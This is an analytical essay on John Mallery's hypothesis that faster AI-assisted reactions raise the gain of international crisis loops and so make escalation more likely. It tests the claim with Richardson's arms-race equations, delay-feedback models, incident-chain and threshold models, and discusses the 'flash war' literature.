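# How faster AI reactions can make international crises more likely

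## The argument that faster reactions destabilise

States in a dispute watch and respond to one another. One side raises an alert or moves a fleet, the other side responds, and the first side then reacts to that response. Most of these exchanges die down, but some turn into crises and a few have turned into wars. Artificial intelligence (AI) can shorten the time between an event and a state's reaction to it. Much of the worry about AI in military and diplomatic work is that the software might make mistakes, such as taking a flock of birds for a missile. But even software that makes no mistakes might make crises more likely, because both sides would react faster.

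An early statement of that second worry takes up one paragraph of a long paper. Mallery (1994), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, was mainly interested in how AI programs could model political decisions, and only briefly in what such programs would do to world politics once governments used them. John Mallery worked in the political science department and the AI laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He presented the paper to the International Studies Association in the spring of 1988; 1994 is the date on the copy that circulates today. His reasoning runs like this:

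1. AI systems reduce the time that states need to act and to react.
2. More actions and reactions can therefore occur in any given period.
3. The higher rate raises the "gain" of the international system.
4. With higher gain, the system is more likely to amplify a small initial disturbance out of all proportion to its size.
5. International security becomes less stable.

Mallery says this chain holds "even if the AI system works correctly". Mallery's paragraph cites earlier work on feedback and arms races, including that of Karl Deutsch and Lewis Richardson, but has no equations or data of its own. It presents a hypothesis, structured clearly enough that each step can be checked separately.

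### Gain, lag and restraint

"Gain" is a term from engineering, and the everyday example is a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker. When someone in the hall coughs, the microphone picks up the sound, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. This is a feedback loop, because each pass starts the next. Between states, a feedback loop occurs when one side's action prompts a reaction that leads the first side to act again.

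The cough is the disturbance that starts the loop. Between two hostile states, it might be a false alarm, a border clash or an exercise that the other side misreads. Gain is the size of a reaction divided by the size of the move it answers, so a state that answers the mobilisation of ten battalions by mobilising twelve has a gain of 1.2. Multiplying the two sides' gains gives the loop gain, which determines whether the disturbance grows or shrinks each time it goes round the loop. Suppose, for illustration, that the cough comes back 80 per cent as strong each time. After ten trips, about a tenth of it is left, too little for anyone to notice. If it comes back at 110 per cent, it is about 2.6 times as strong after ten trips and keeps growing into a howl, even though the equipment has no fault.

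Lag is the time between an event and the reaction to it. When a microphone in a hall picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the lag depends mostly on how far the sound has to travel. Restraint is anything that weakens or stops the disturbance as it goes round, such as a heavy curtain or a technician who turns the volume down. States are restrained by the cost of mobilising, fatigue, diplomacy, and officials who insist on checking a report before anyone acts on it.

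Moving the microphone nearer to the loudspeaker shortens the lag and also raises the gain, because sound is louder close to the loudspeaker. The higher gain starts the howl. The shorter lag only makes the howl build sooner once the loop gain is above one, because the sound makes more trips around the loop each second. Engineers treat lag and gain as separate quantities, but Mallery uses "gain" more loosely, to cover how fast reactions follow as well. His step from a higher rate of reactions to a higher gain is therefore the part of the argument that most needs support, and he gives none in the paragraph.

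"Stability" is also ambiguous. In the microphone example, a system is stable if disturbances die away, and Mallery means roughly this. Strategists talk more often about crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or escalating. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) quote a 1985 definition from the US Office of Technology Assessment. Under that definition, a weapon is destabilising if, in a crisis, it adds significant incentives to launch a nuclear attack, particularly before there is much time to gather reliable information.

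The 1985 definition is about motives, whereas Mallery is concerned with how the loop behaves. Two governments could each be certain that a first strike would be ruinous and still spend a week answering each other's alerts with slightly larger ones. Decision time, the time people have to judge a warning or an incident before they must act, matters to both ideas. A government with only minutes can check less, and it may also fear losing its forces if it waits.

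### Missile defence and the RAND simulation

Mallery was writing in the years of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. Decision-makers, he wrote, had only seconds or minutes to choose an action and weigh its consequences. Altmann and Sauer give the flight time of Cold War ballistic missiles as 10 to 30 minutes, and that of bombers and cruise missiles as several hours, so Mallery's "seconds" would leave even less time than the already short flight of a ballistic missile.

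There was a serious case for automation. American command posts and communications were vulnerable, so an incoming strike might leave a president with only one option, to launch a full retaliation while it was still possible to give orders. Mallery cites the political scientist Stephen Cimbala for the argument that only AI could keep a limited reply available, because it could assess the attack, select a response and launch a carefully measured retaliation within seconds. Supporters of faster machines therefore wanted them partly for the sake of moderation, and they may have been right about that. But a machine that made a nuclear war smaller could still make a crisis more likely, and Mallery's reasoning concerns only the likelihood of a crisis.

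He could also point to a real program, an "expert system" that Paul Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had recently delivered to the Defense Department. Expert systems apply knowledge that their builders have written down as rules, and this one simulated strategic decisions in nuclear confrontations between the United States and the Soviet Union. It reached its users about four years after design began. Its developers warned that people should use it only for study and never in an operational role. The program supports Mallery's view of how quickly governments take up such tools, in this case before scientific scrutiny had established whether the simulation was valid. It is not evidence for the claim about gain, because it shortened nobody's reaction time.

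Mallery expected the uptake to continue, either because the superpowers competed through technology or because bureaucracies with adequate budgets tend to adopt whatever makes them more effective. He had office software in mind as well as weapons. Such software would help foreign ministries find information and respond sooner, and he compared the likely result to an arms race. If adversaries make the same improvements, every side may have quicker staff but face a less predictable world. He thought the danger was greatest among large bureaucracies that plan against each other without shared norms to restrain them.

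In one footnote, Mallery used this point to criticise neoclassical economic models, which often assume perfect information because people who know everything relevant can choose rationally. He counted short decision times as one dimension of perfect information, and objected that they destabilise a system by raising its gain. He was thinking of the volatile currency and stock markets of the 1980s. In his view, some delay is useful because a disturbance can fade while people are still deciding, whereas an economist would usually treat delay as friction and try to remove it.

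### Whether the system works, and what its existence does

Mallery separated two questions about automated decision-makers. His first-order question is whether the system will work as intended, which depends on its reliability and on whether the model inside it is valid. His second-order question is what the existence of such systems means for the international system.

Engineers can test one country's warning software against its specification, checking whether it detects missiles, ignores birds, and recommends what military doctrine prescribes. Even if the software passes every test, they will not know the loop gain, which is how strongly each round of reactions amplifies the last, because it depends on both sides' reactions and they cannot test the adversary's software. Sensible reactions do not rule out escalation either. A country may prudently raise its alert level in response to a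 rival's alert, and a prudent rival will then respond to that.

A fictional scenario from NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, illustrates how this might happen. An American advisory system, EARS, infers that China might be considering a lightning strike on islands held by American allies in the South China Sea, and recommends a stronger military posture to deter it. American leaders raise the threat level and order a show of force. A Chinese system, AMAS, detects signs of the American move, infers that the United States is preparing a strike, and recommends a limited pre-emptive attack on American, Vietnamese and Philippine bases. Chinese leaders authorise the attack five minutes after the American order.

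People make both decisions in this story, five minutes apart, and neither program crashes or misfires. But AMAS's assessment of American intentions is wrong, so a sceptic could fairly reply that it does not work as intended and that better software would have avoided the war. I think the sceptic is only partly right, because Mallery's distinction blurs when a program is meant to predict what an opponent will do. Such a prediction can come true because somebody acted on it, as when EARS predicted that China might attack and China did so within minutes.

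### From coupled alerts to "flash war"

The idea that two careful militaries can push each other to higher alert is older than Mallery's paper. In his 1983 book *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, Paul Bracken described how warning sensors had tied the American and Soviet forces together. Each side could detect the other's alert almost at once. It might not know what the alert meant, but it had to take precautions, which the other side would then detect. Bracken called this tight coupling. Officers following sensible procedures could produce this cycle without any AI or broken equipment. Mallery, who cites Bracken's 1983 work only in passing, added the description of the problem in terms of gain and suggested that AI would speed up the exchange.

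Twenty years after the conference paper, Eric Engle quoted Mallery's passage on gain in a footnote to *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008). He was criticising CONSIM, an early conflict simulator whose designers believed that computers would make better decisions than people. His own summary, however, changes the argument into a worry about whether the software works. He writes of computers amplifying erroneous messages, and of a machine repeating a tiny undetected error millions of times until it becomes a huge one. In Mallery's version, the disturbance need not be an error and could be a real border clash that everyone reports correctly.

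*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, draws on Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems with tightly coupled parts will inevitably have accidents, given enough time. Paul Scharre is a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In tightly coupled systems, failures spread from one part to the next before anyone can respond. These systems lack "slack", meaning time between interactions and room for people to use judgement or bend the rules, which overlaps with much of what this report calls lag and restraint. Scharre adds that militaries, unlike power stations, face an adversary. Competition quickens the pace, and rivals do not share their algorithms. Regulators can halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast, but war has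 no arbiter who can pause the fighting.

By 2018 the danger was being called "flash war", by analogy with stock market "flash crashes". The term means fighting that starts or escalates through interacting automated systems faster than people can intervene. Scharre used it as the title of one part of his book *Army of None*, and in Foreign Policy (2018) he called the prospect "downright disastrous". The term has since spread through the policy debate, for instance in *Flash Wars*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades before war becomes too fast for humans to control. He also described an "arms race in speed", in which militaries that distrust automated decisions adopt them anyway to keep up.

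Tshilidzi Marwala makes a recent version of this argument in *The Politics of Speed*, published by United Nations University in April 2026. He argues that governments must pay attention to the speed of AI systems as well as their accuracy, which is close to Mallery's pair of questions. He imagines an AI that estimates a 70 per cent chance of aggression by an adversary and takes up a defensive stance. The adversary's AI interprets the stance as a warning of imminent attack and reacts, which seems to confirm the first AI's estimate.

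Mallery is the only one of these writers who argues from gain, which determines how large a response is rather than how soon it comes. Engle uses the word only in quotation, and Bracken writes about coupling. Altmann and Sauer, Scharre, and Marwala write about speed and how automated systems interact, and they mostly assume that a faster exchange is more dangerous. But Marwala's two systems escalate because each answers a defensive move with something at least as threatening. If each response were smaller than the one before, the same systems running at the same speed would end the exchange within seconds.

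## When speed raises the gain and when it does not

Mallery did not support his claim that faster reactions raise the gain, but it can be tested with the definitions and equations of three writers he cites: the political scientist Karl Deutsch, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson.

Deutsch compared governing to steering. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), he described governments that have a goal, receive information about how far away it is, act, and then check how much closer they have come. Powell (1985), in *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, quotes the passage in which he lists four quantities that decide whether such steering succeeds. A searchlight crew trying to keep its beam on an aircraft has to deal with all four:

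- Load is how far and how fast the target moves. An aircraft that swerves is a heavier load than one that flies straight.
- Lag is the time between receiving information about the target and carrying out the response.
- Gain is how much the behaviour actually changes with each correction, or how far the crew swings the lamp.
- Lead is how far ahead of its last known position the crew can accurately predict the target.

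Success becomes less likely as load and lag increase, and more likely as lead increases. More gain helps up to a point, but with too much, a searchlight crew will swing the lamp past the aircraft and have to bring it back.

That definition of gain does not include speed. A few pages away, however, Deutsch turns the four quantities into questions about governments and describes gain as "the speed and size of the reaction". He asks how quickly bureaucracies, interest groups and citizens recommit their resources. Mallery could therefore cite Deutsch in support of his own looser use of the word. But if gain includes speed, faster reactions raise it by definition, and nobody has yet shown that disturbances will grow as a result.

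Deutsch was also describing a corrective loop, in which each reaction pushes the system back towards where it should be. A shorter lag improves such a loop, and so does software that predicts well, because it adds lead. A faster rival works against these improvements because it is a heavier load. Two governments that both cut their lag might therefore end up no better at tracking each other, but that alone is not a reason to expect small disturbances to become large ones.

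Ashby's test for stability comes closer to Mallery's concern. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he proposed following a small displacement once around a loop and adding the returning effect to the original displacement. If the result is smaller than the original displacement, the system is usually stable. The test depends on the size and direction of the returning effect, not on how long it takes to return. Ashby warned that the test becomes unreliable when there are complications, and delays are one such complication.

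*Design for a Brain* (1952) points out that joining two systems that are each stable on their own may make them unstable.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker who made his name in the mathematics of weather. He began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known pair describes an arms race between two countries:

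dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients k and l are how strongly each country arms in response to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b represent restraint, the rates at which fatigue and the expense of keeping up weapons pull the levels back down. The constants g and h are standing grievances, positive when a country is dissatisfied and negative when it is content. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained that he left out the countries' names because he supposed the motives to be common to mankind, although the numbers could differ between nations.

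*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that k, l, a and b all have the dimension of one divided by time. They are rates, such as "0.8 per week", which is how speed enters the model. A country that builds up twice as fast against the same threat has twice the k.

Gain is a ratio of two such rates. If the second country holds its arms steady at y, the first country's level, x, stops changing once ax equals ky + g. Each extra unit of y therefore eventually adds k/a units to x, so the first country's gain is k/a. The second country's gain is likewise l/b, and the loop gain is their product, kl/(ab).

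The condition for stability follows in a few lines. Let X and Y be the distances of x and y from the levels at which both countries would stay put. The grievances cancel, which leaves dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Now look for a disturbance that grows or shrinks at a constant rate r, so that dX/dt = rX and dY/dt = rY. Substituting gives (r + a)X = kY and (r + b)Y = lX, and multiplying these together gives

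(r + a)(r + b) = kl.

When r is zero, the left side is ab. If kl is larger than ab, some positive r satisfies the equation, and a disturbance grows. If kl is smaller, both solutions for r are negative, because their sum, −(a + b), is negative and their product, ab − kl, is positive, so every disturbance dies out. The pair is therefore stable when ab > kl, meaning the loop gain is below one.

This condition does not include grievances, so two countries with none can still enter an arms race if their reactions are strong enough. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was defensiveness. Ashby's remark about joining systems also applies here, because each country's arms level settles when the other's is fixed, whatever the value of k or l, and instability can appear only when both are free to react.

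### Doubling the rates

Suppose a and b are both 1 per week and k and l are both 0.8 per week. Each country then has a gain of 0.8, so the loop gain is 0.64. If something pushes both countries 10 units above their resting levels, the excess shrinks at a rate of 0.2 per week, halving about every three and a half weeks. The table compares this case with three ways of speeding things up.

| What changes | a and b | k and l | Loop gain | Excess of 10 after five weeks |
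|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 3.7 |
| All four rates double | 2 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Only the reactions double | 1 | 1.6 | 2.56 | 201 |
| Only restraint doubles | 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

If every rate doubles, the same things happen in the same order at twice the speed. The disturbance was already dying out, so it now dies out twice as fast. Mallery's step fails in this case because there are more actions and reactions each week, but the gain has not changed.

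If only the reactions double, the excess doubles about every eight days and is 20 times its original size after five weeks, which is the effect he feared. One country can also cause growth on its own. If its k rises to 1.6 while the second country's l stays at 0.8, the loop gain is 1.28, which is enough for slow growth.

So in Richardson's model, speed destabilises only if reactions quicken more than restraint does. How much more depends on how far the loop gain was below one to begin with. With the numbers above, it reaches one when k and l have grown by a quarter relative to a and b. If AI made both countries' reactions ten times as fast, restraint would have to become more than eight times as fast to keep the pair stable.

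Whether restraint would keep up depends partly on what a stands for. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson took a to mean fatigue, but that the same equation fits if a is the speed at which a country adjusts towards the level of arms it wants, or a measure of bureaucratic inertia. Mallery's step depends on which reading is used. Software does not make a treasury run out of money sooner, so if a is fatigue, faster reactions raise only k and the loop gain goes up. If a is the speed of adjustment, a quicker ministry reaches its target sooner, whether that means adding arms or cutting them, so k and a rise together and the loop gain does not change.

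Whether speed raises the gain also depends on what a country wants. Richardson considered a version in which each side reacts to the difference between the other's arms and its own, so the first equation becomes dx/dt = K(y − x) − ax + g. A country like this stops reacting once it has drawn level. Its gain is K/(K + a), which approaches one as K increases but never reaches it, so two such countries are always stable, however fast they react. Richardson rejected this version as a full description because arms races do happen.

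A small change to his rejected version brings the danger back. Suppose each country wants 12 battalions for every 10 of its rival's, so that the reaction term is K(1.2y − x), and fatigue is again 1 per week. If K is 2 per week, fatigue keeps each country well short of its ambition. Each country's gain is then 0.8, and the loop gain is 0.64. If K is 10, each country gets most of the way to what it wants before fatigue can hold it back. The loop gain is then about 1.19, and the two countries race. The threshold is K = 5. The governments are no more ambitious or hostile than before; they only pursue their aims faster. This is the clearest case in which Mallery is right, but it requires that both countries want superiority and that slowness was helping to hold them back.

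The historical evidence cannot show how often real countries behave like this. Richardson applied his equations to the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients and plotted each year's increase against the level of spending. The four points lay close to a straight line, whose slope implies that k − a was about 0.73 per year, so reactions outweighed restraint.

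However, the slope gives only the difference between k and a, whereas loop gain depends on their ratio. Spending would have followed the same path whether a was 0.2 and k was 0.93, for a loop gain of about 22, or a was 5 and k was 5.73, for a loop gain of about 1.3. If a later arms race ran twice as fast, a historian could not conclude from the pace alone that the gain had risen.

The fit may not be evidence that the countries are reacting to each other. Smith points out that spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a military-industrial complex, or because both countries are responding to a third. Surveys of the research have found only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appears to have broken down around when both went nuclear. Smith also distinguishes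 stability in an arms race from strategic stability, since runaway spending could end in bankruptcy instead of war.

These are good reasons not to use the equations for forecasting. They matter less for Mallery's claim, which is an argument about how speed affects gain. In the equations, speed raises gain in one case but not in another, so the step from faster reactions to higher gain does not hold for all reacting systems. The equations also apply to more than budgets. As Smith notes, x and y can stand for hostility as well as weapons, and a time scale of days suits a crisis better than one of years.

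The number of countries can also affect stability. Smith mentions that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair is stable. For example, with the figures used earlier, restraint at 1 and reactions at 0.8, any two of the countries calm down. But if all three react at 0.8 to each of the other two, each has a combined reaction rate of 1.6, and a shared disturbance grows as fast as it did in the table when only the reactions doubled.

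### The engineer's objection

A control engineer might argue the opposite of Mallery, because engineers who want to stabilise a machine usually try to reduce its lag. Hayes explains in *Everything Is Under Control* that high gain makes a controller respond promptly to disturbances, but a controller that responds too vigorously can enlarge them, and the danger is greatest when there are delays in the loop. His example is a shower that runs too cool. You turn the valve, nothing happens for a few seconds, so you turn it further.

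The simplest equation for this problem is

dx/dt = −c·x(t − T).

Here x is the distance from the level someone wants, c is how strongly they correct it, and T is the lag. The latest figure they have is x(t − T), the distance at time t − T. The minus sign makes the loop corrective.

Suppose a government has agreed to limit its patrols near a border but has had 10 too many for the past day, and its reports are always one day old. If c is 0.5 per day, the excess falls to 5 after one day and about 1 after two, then dips slightly below zero and settles. If c is 2 per day, the government spends the whole first day cutting patrols in response to yesterday's excess of 10, and ends the day 10 short. It keeps cutting because its reports still show an excess, and half a day later it is 15 short. It then adds back too many, and on the fourth day it has about 21 more than the limit. Each swing is larger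 than the last because the government is responding too strongly to day-old reports.

The boundary between settling and swinging is at cT = π/2, or about 1.57. There, x swings back and forth without the swings growing or shrinking. This requires the correction to be strongest when x passes through zero, so the news must be a quarter of a cycle old. Since the news is T old, a full cycle lasts 4T. In a regular swing, the fastest rate of change is 2π/(4T) times the largest deviation. The strongest correction is c times the largest deviation. The two must be equal, so c = 2π/(4T), which gives cT = π/2.

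With c at 2 per day, the government could stabilize the loop by getting its reports in less than about 19 hours, without acting any less firmly. AI that brought information to officials sooner would make this loop more stable, contrary to what one would expect from Mallery's argument.

Some loops between rival states are corrective, as when governments verify agreed limits, explain exercises over hotlines or pull back ships that have come too close to each other. The objection is correct for these loops if the faster system shortens T. It fails if the system only lets a government act more forcefully on news that is as old as before, because that raises c. For example, if software wrote orders in seconds but the inspection report still took a day, the patrols would swing more widely.

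Mallery, though, was writing about escalation, a reinforcing loop in which each reaction pushes the system further in the direction it was already going. Cutting the lag has a different effect in such a loop, so the objection does not apply.

### Lag in a reinforcing loop

If Richardson's two countries each respond to the arms the other had some time ago, while restraint still acts at once, the lag affects how quickly their arms levels change. As with the microphone and loudspeaker, it does not change the threshold beyond which the arms race runs away.

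A country that reacts slowly responds to its rival's level last week instead of its level today. At the threshold, where a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, the two levels are the same, so the delay makes no difference. Above the threshold, levels are rising, so last week's figure is too low. Each country responds less than it would to today's figure, which slows the race but does not stop it. Below the threshold, levels are falling, so last week's figure is too high and calm takes longer to return.

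With a lag of T on each side, the earlier equation becomes (r + a)(r + b) = kl·e^(−2rT). When r is zero, the exponential equals one for any T, so the dividing line between growth and decay is still ab = kl. In the example where only the reactions had doubled, a one-week lag slows the excess from doubling about every 1.2 weeks to doubling about every 2.8. In the original stable example, the same lag lengthens the time the excess takes to halve from about 3.5 weeks to 6.4. If AI removed the lag, it would speed up an existing arms race and end a passing scare sooner, but it would not turn a scare into a race.

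Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proves a matching result for a different reinforcing loop, in which AI helps researchers build better AI. He describes the result as an instance of the stability theory of "positive delay systems", which have lags and in which a rise in one quantity never pushes another down. In his model, too, a general speed-up scales the feedback and the damping equally, so it does not move the threshold. The lag also limits how fast the loop can run. In the two-country case, if each country has a gain of 1.6 and waits a week for its news, the disturbance cannot grow by more than a factor of 1.6 per week in the long run, however fast the rest of their machinery becomes. When a loop is already unstable, a slow step protects people by giving them time, which they lose if the step is removed.

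The result no longer holds if restraint is late as well. For example, two countries might react to each other at once, while the officials who hold their own forces back work from reports that are a week old. With restraint at 1 and reactions at 0.8, the pair is only just stable, since the lag can be no longer than about 1.07 weeks. (For two identical countries with restraint a and reaction k, the limit is arccos(k/a) divided by the square root of a² − k².) If all four rates double, as in the second row of the table, the loop gain remains at 0.64, but the limit halves to a little under four days. Week-old reports then make the pair unstable. Its forces swing between alerts that go too high and stand-downs that go too low, and the swings get larger.

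Speeding up a crisis is therefore harmless only if every part of it speeds up by the same factor, including the delays. Faster weapons and orders can destabilise two countries even if their loop gain stays the same, because the countries are still basing their restraint on old information. In this case, Mallery would have been right about the result but wrong about the cause.

### Where the step does hold

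Mallery's best evidence that restraint would fall behind comes from his comparison with financial markets. When large sums leave a country with low interest rates, he noted, its currency falls, which slows the outflow. This brake works through prices, which move as fast as the trading does. International security, Mallery wrote, has no clear equivalent. The costs of a mobilisation may take weeks to be felt, and an envoy needs time to arrange a meeting. Some kinds of restraint could speed up, since the software that drafts a military response could also check a suspicious report or draft a reassuring message. Whether they speed up as much as reactions do depends on how governments use the software, and can't be worked out from an equation.

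Speed can also raise the gain more directly, by leaving officials less time to reassess a threat before they respond. In the lagged version of Richardson's model, a country answers last week's threat at full strength even if the threat has since shrunk, but real officials can look again before they act. Suppose that the alarm caused by a misread exercise halves each day as more information comes in, and that each government responds with one and a half times whatever alarm remains. If both wait a day, each has a gain of 0.75 and the loop gain is about 0.56, so the scare fades. If both respond at once, each has a gain of 1.5 and the loop gain is 2.25, so the scare grows. In this example, waiting restrains both governments, so cutting the delay raises the gain in the strict sense.

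Waiting reduces the response only when the disturbance fades. A new missile base is still there a day later, so waiting does not make the response to it any smaller. Waiting also does not help if a message sits in a queue for an hour and the official who reads it acts without checking whether it is still true. Richardson, as quoted by Smith, said his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The gain need not rise if AI gives people the same facts sooner and they still stop to think, but if AI saves time by removing that pause, governments come closer to behaving as the equations assume.

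Speed can also raise the gain by changing what a move appears to mean. Mallery thought that trading programs had made stock prices more volatile because they responded to how fast a price was moving as well as to its direction. Governments may do something similar. Suppose a rival mobilises ten battalions over a month and a government responds with five. If the same ten appeared overnight, they might look like preparation for an attack, and the government might respond with twelve. The gain would rise from 0.5 to 1.2, although the rival's move was the same size. The effect might wear off if both sides come to treat overnight mobilisation as routine. Until then, faster reactions would make each side's ordinary precautions look more threatening to the other.

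## How a small disturbance grows into a crisis

A faulty radar or a scuffle between border patrols does little harm by itself. It becomes a crisis only if the reactions add up to something much larger, and Mallery expected faster reactions to make that more likely. The simplest way this can happen is compounding, in which each reaction is slightly larger than the move that prompted it.

### Reactions that compound

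Suppose that every reaction is 10 per cent larger than the move before it, a gain of 1.1, and that senior officials stop the exchange after an hour. If each reaction takes 20 minutes, there is time for three, and the last is about 1.3 times the size of the original disturbance. If each takes one minute, with the same gain, there is time for 60, and the last is about 300 times the original size.

With a gain of 0.9, speed has the opposite effect. After an hour, the disturbance is still at 73 per cent of its original size if each reaction takes 20 minutes, but at less than 1 per cent if each takes one minute, so the officials have nothing left to deal with when they arrive.

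The exchange multiplies the disturbance by G^(H/L), where G is the gain, H is the time until somebody halts the exchange, and L is the lag before each reaction. For a given gain, the growth depends only on the ratio of H to L, so making reactions 20 times faster has the same effect as making officials 20 times slower to step in. If the lag fell from 20 minutes to one, officials would have to halt the exchange after three minutes to keep the growth the same.

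A fast exchange is also harder to predict, because nobody knows the gain exactly. After three reactions, a gain of either 0.98 or 1.02 leaves the disturbance within about 6 per cent of its original size. After 60 reactions, a gain of 0.98 has cut the disturbance to less than a third, while a gain of 1.02 has more than tripled it. A planner who could estimate the gain to within a few per cent could be confident about the slow exchange, but would not know whether the fast one would fade or grow.

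No real exchange can keep multiplying indefinitely. A government that starts by moving ten battalions can't finish by moving 3,000, because no army has that many. Growth stops when one side runs out of forces or targets, or when somebody orders a halt. Suppose each side has 200 drones near a border and the exchange starts with one. At a gain of 1.1, it takes 56 reactions to reach the full 200. That takes just under an hour if each reaction takes one minute, and almost 19 hours if each takes 20 minutes. Diplomats have most of a day to act before the slower exchange reaches that limit.

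A military can do only a few things within a minute. It can change alert levels, jam signals, carry out cyber operations and redirect weapons already in the air, but it can't reposition ships or armoured divisions. An exchange at machine speed would therefore slow down once the two sides had used the forces already in place. This limits how far compounding reactions alone could escalate a crisis, although the forces already in place may be enough to start a war.

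Compounding can produce very large outcomes, but until it reaches a limit it is linear, so doubling the disturbance doubles the outcome. In a non-linear process, doubling the disturbance might have no effect or might change the outcome greatly, and two almost identical disturbances can lead to very different outcomes. People usually have something closer to a non-linear process in mind when they say that a shooting or a radar fault "caused" a war.

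### Chains of incidents

A crisis can also grow when separate incidents set off others, even if none is larger than the last. A collision at sea might lead to a search, and the search to a warning shot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each incident would cause an average of 1.2 others, but human checks stop 30 per cent of those, leaving an average of 0.84. A check might be an analyst who recognises a radar fault, or an officer who telephones the other side before acting.

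The first incident leads to 0.84 more on average, those lead to 0.84² more, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.84), so every chain eventually ends and contains about six incidents on average, counting the first.

Without the checks, the average rises to 1.2, but many chains still end by luck, because an incident that causes 1.2 others on average will sometimes cause none. To work out how many, assume that the number of new incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. Call s the chance that a chain never ends by itself. Of the 1.2 new incidents, an average of 1.2s start chains that never end. The chance that none of them does is e^(−1.2s), and only then does the whole chain end. So

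1 − s = e^(−1.2s),

which gives s ≈ 0.31. About 31 per cent of chains would continue until forces ran out or a government called a halt.

| Share of new incidents that checks stop | Average caused by each incident | Average length of chain | Chains that never end by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.84 | 6 | None |
| 20% | 0.96 | 25 | None |
| 10% | 1.08 | No limit | 14% |
| 0% | 1.2 | No limit | 31% |

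The boundary is one sixth, about 17 per cent, where each incident causes one other on average. If the checks weaken from 30 to 20 per cent, chains become four times as long but still all end, so a government might conclude that it can cope. A further drop to 10 per cent produces chains that do not end.

This calculation does not include speed. If incidents follow one another ten times as fast but checks still stop 30 per cent of them, every chain still ends, only sooner. Faster reactions make a crisis more likely if they leave less time for checks, so that the next incident happens before the analyst has finished looking at the radar. Software that helped the analyst finish sooner would make a crisis less likely. With compounding, speed could do harm only if the gain was above one, but here speed can push a safe system over the boundary by itself if it lets enough incidents past the checks.

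The risk also grows with the number of disturbances. If checks stop only 10 per cent of new incidents, any one disturbance probably won't start an endless chain, but there is a nearly 80 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. Two governments could therefore get through several scares without trouble and learn little about how safe they are.

The Poisson assumption is the weakest part of this example. Real incidents are not independent, because a government that has had three scares in a week will probably treat the fourth more seriously. It may check everything twice, or it may stop giving the other side the benefit of the doubt, in which case the gain rises with hostility.

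### Thresholds

Governments often ignore a minor provocation and respond strongly to a moderate one. When relations are already terrible, they may have little room to respond more strongly. A graph of one side's reaction against the other's hostility is therefore S-shaped, flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

The psychologist Dean Pruitt worked for decades on how such relations change. *Stability and sudden change in interpersonal and international affairs* (Pruitt, 1969) treated quarrels between people and between countries together. *Attractor landscapes and reaction functions in escalation and de-escalation* (Pruitt and Nowak, 2014) compared the S-shaped reaction function with a model in which a conflict settles into one of several states, called attractors, as a ball rolls into one of several valleys. Pruitt and Nowak also listed conditions that change the shape or position of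 the curve, which changes how stable the calmer and more hostile states are.

A simple formula shows how the curve produces two such states. Give hostility a score, with 0 for calm and 8 for the edge of war, and suppose each side answers a score of h with

10h²/(h² + 16).

A move of 1 gets a reaction of about 0.6, a gain of 0.6; a move of 4 gets a reaction of 5, a gain of 1.25; and a move of 9 gets a reaction of about 8.4, a gain of 0.93. The gain is exactly 1 at scores of 2 and 8. Below 2, each reaction is weaker than the last and the two sides return to calm. Between 2 and 8, each reaction is stronger than the last and hostility climbs to 8, where it stays.

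Disturbances of 1.9 and 2.1 look much alike for the first few reactions. After four reactions, the first has fallen to 1.4 and the second has risen to 2.7. After ten, the first has vanished and the second has reached 7.4. The initial difference of 0.2 determines whether there is a crisis. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, the gain is the same for moves of every size, so a pair of countries that can absorb a small disturbance can also absorb a large one.

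Withdrawing the original provocation will not end a crisis of this kind. If a concession lowers hostility from 8 to 5, the next reactions push it back up, because the gain at 5 is still above one. A concession has a lasting effect only if it brings hostility below 2. Conflicts that nobody seems able to end may work like this. *Intractable conflict as a dynamical system* attributes them largely to the loss of negative feedback (corrective loops). It adds that if a conflict has more than one attractor, one of them may be peaceful, and the parties can try to reach it.

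They can also try to remove the hostile state altogether. Vallacher, Coleman and colleagues discuss this approach in *Attracted to Conflict* as changing the number and type of attractors. In the example, the gain is never more than 1.25. If both sides made every reaction more than a fifth weaker, the gain would stay below one at every level of hostility, and even a serious clash would die away. Making every reaction a quarter stronger would instead lower the threshold from 2 to about 1.4, so some scares that used to fade would become crises.

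As in Richardson's model, a shorter lag does not move the threshold. Quick reactions can even help when incidents come close together. Two incidents of 1.2 at the same moment add up to 2.4, which is over the threshold. But after two reactions, the first incident has faded to 0.4, so a second one then brings the total to only 1.6. Two days between the incidents are therefore enough to prevent a crisis if each reaction takes a day, but not if each takes a week. Speed is dangerous here if it also makes the reactions stronger or brings the incidents closer together.

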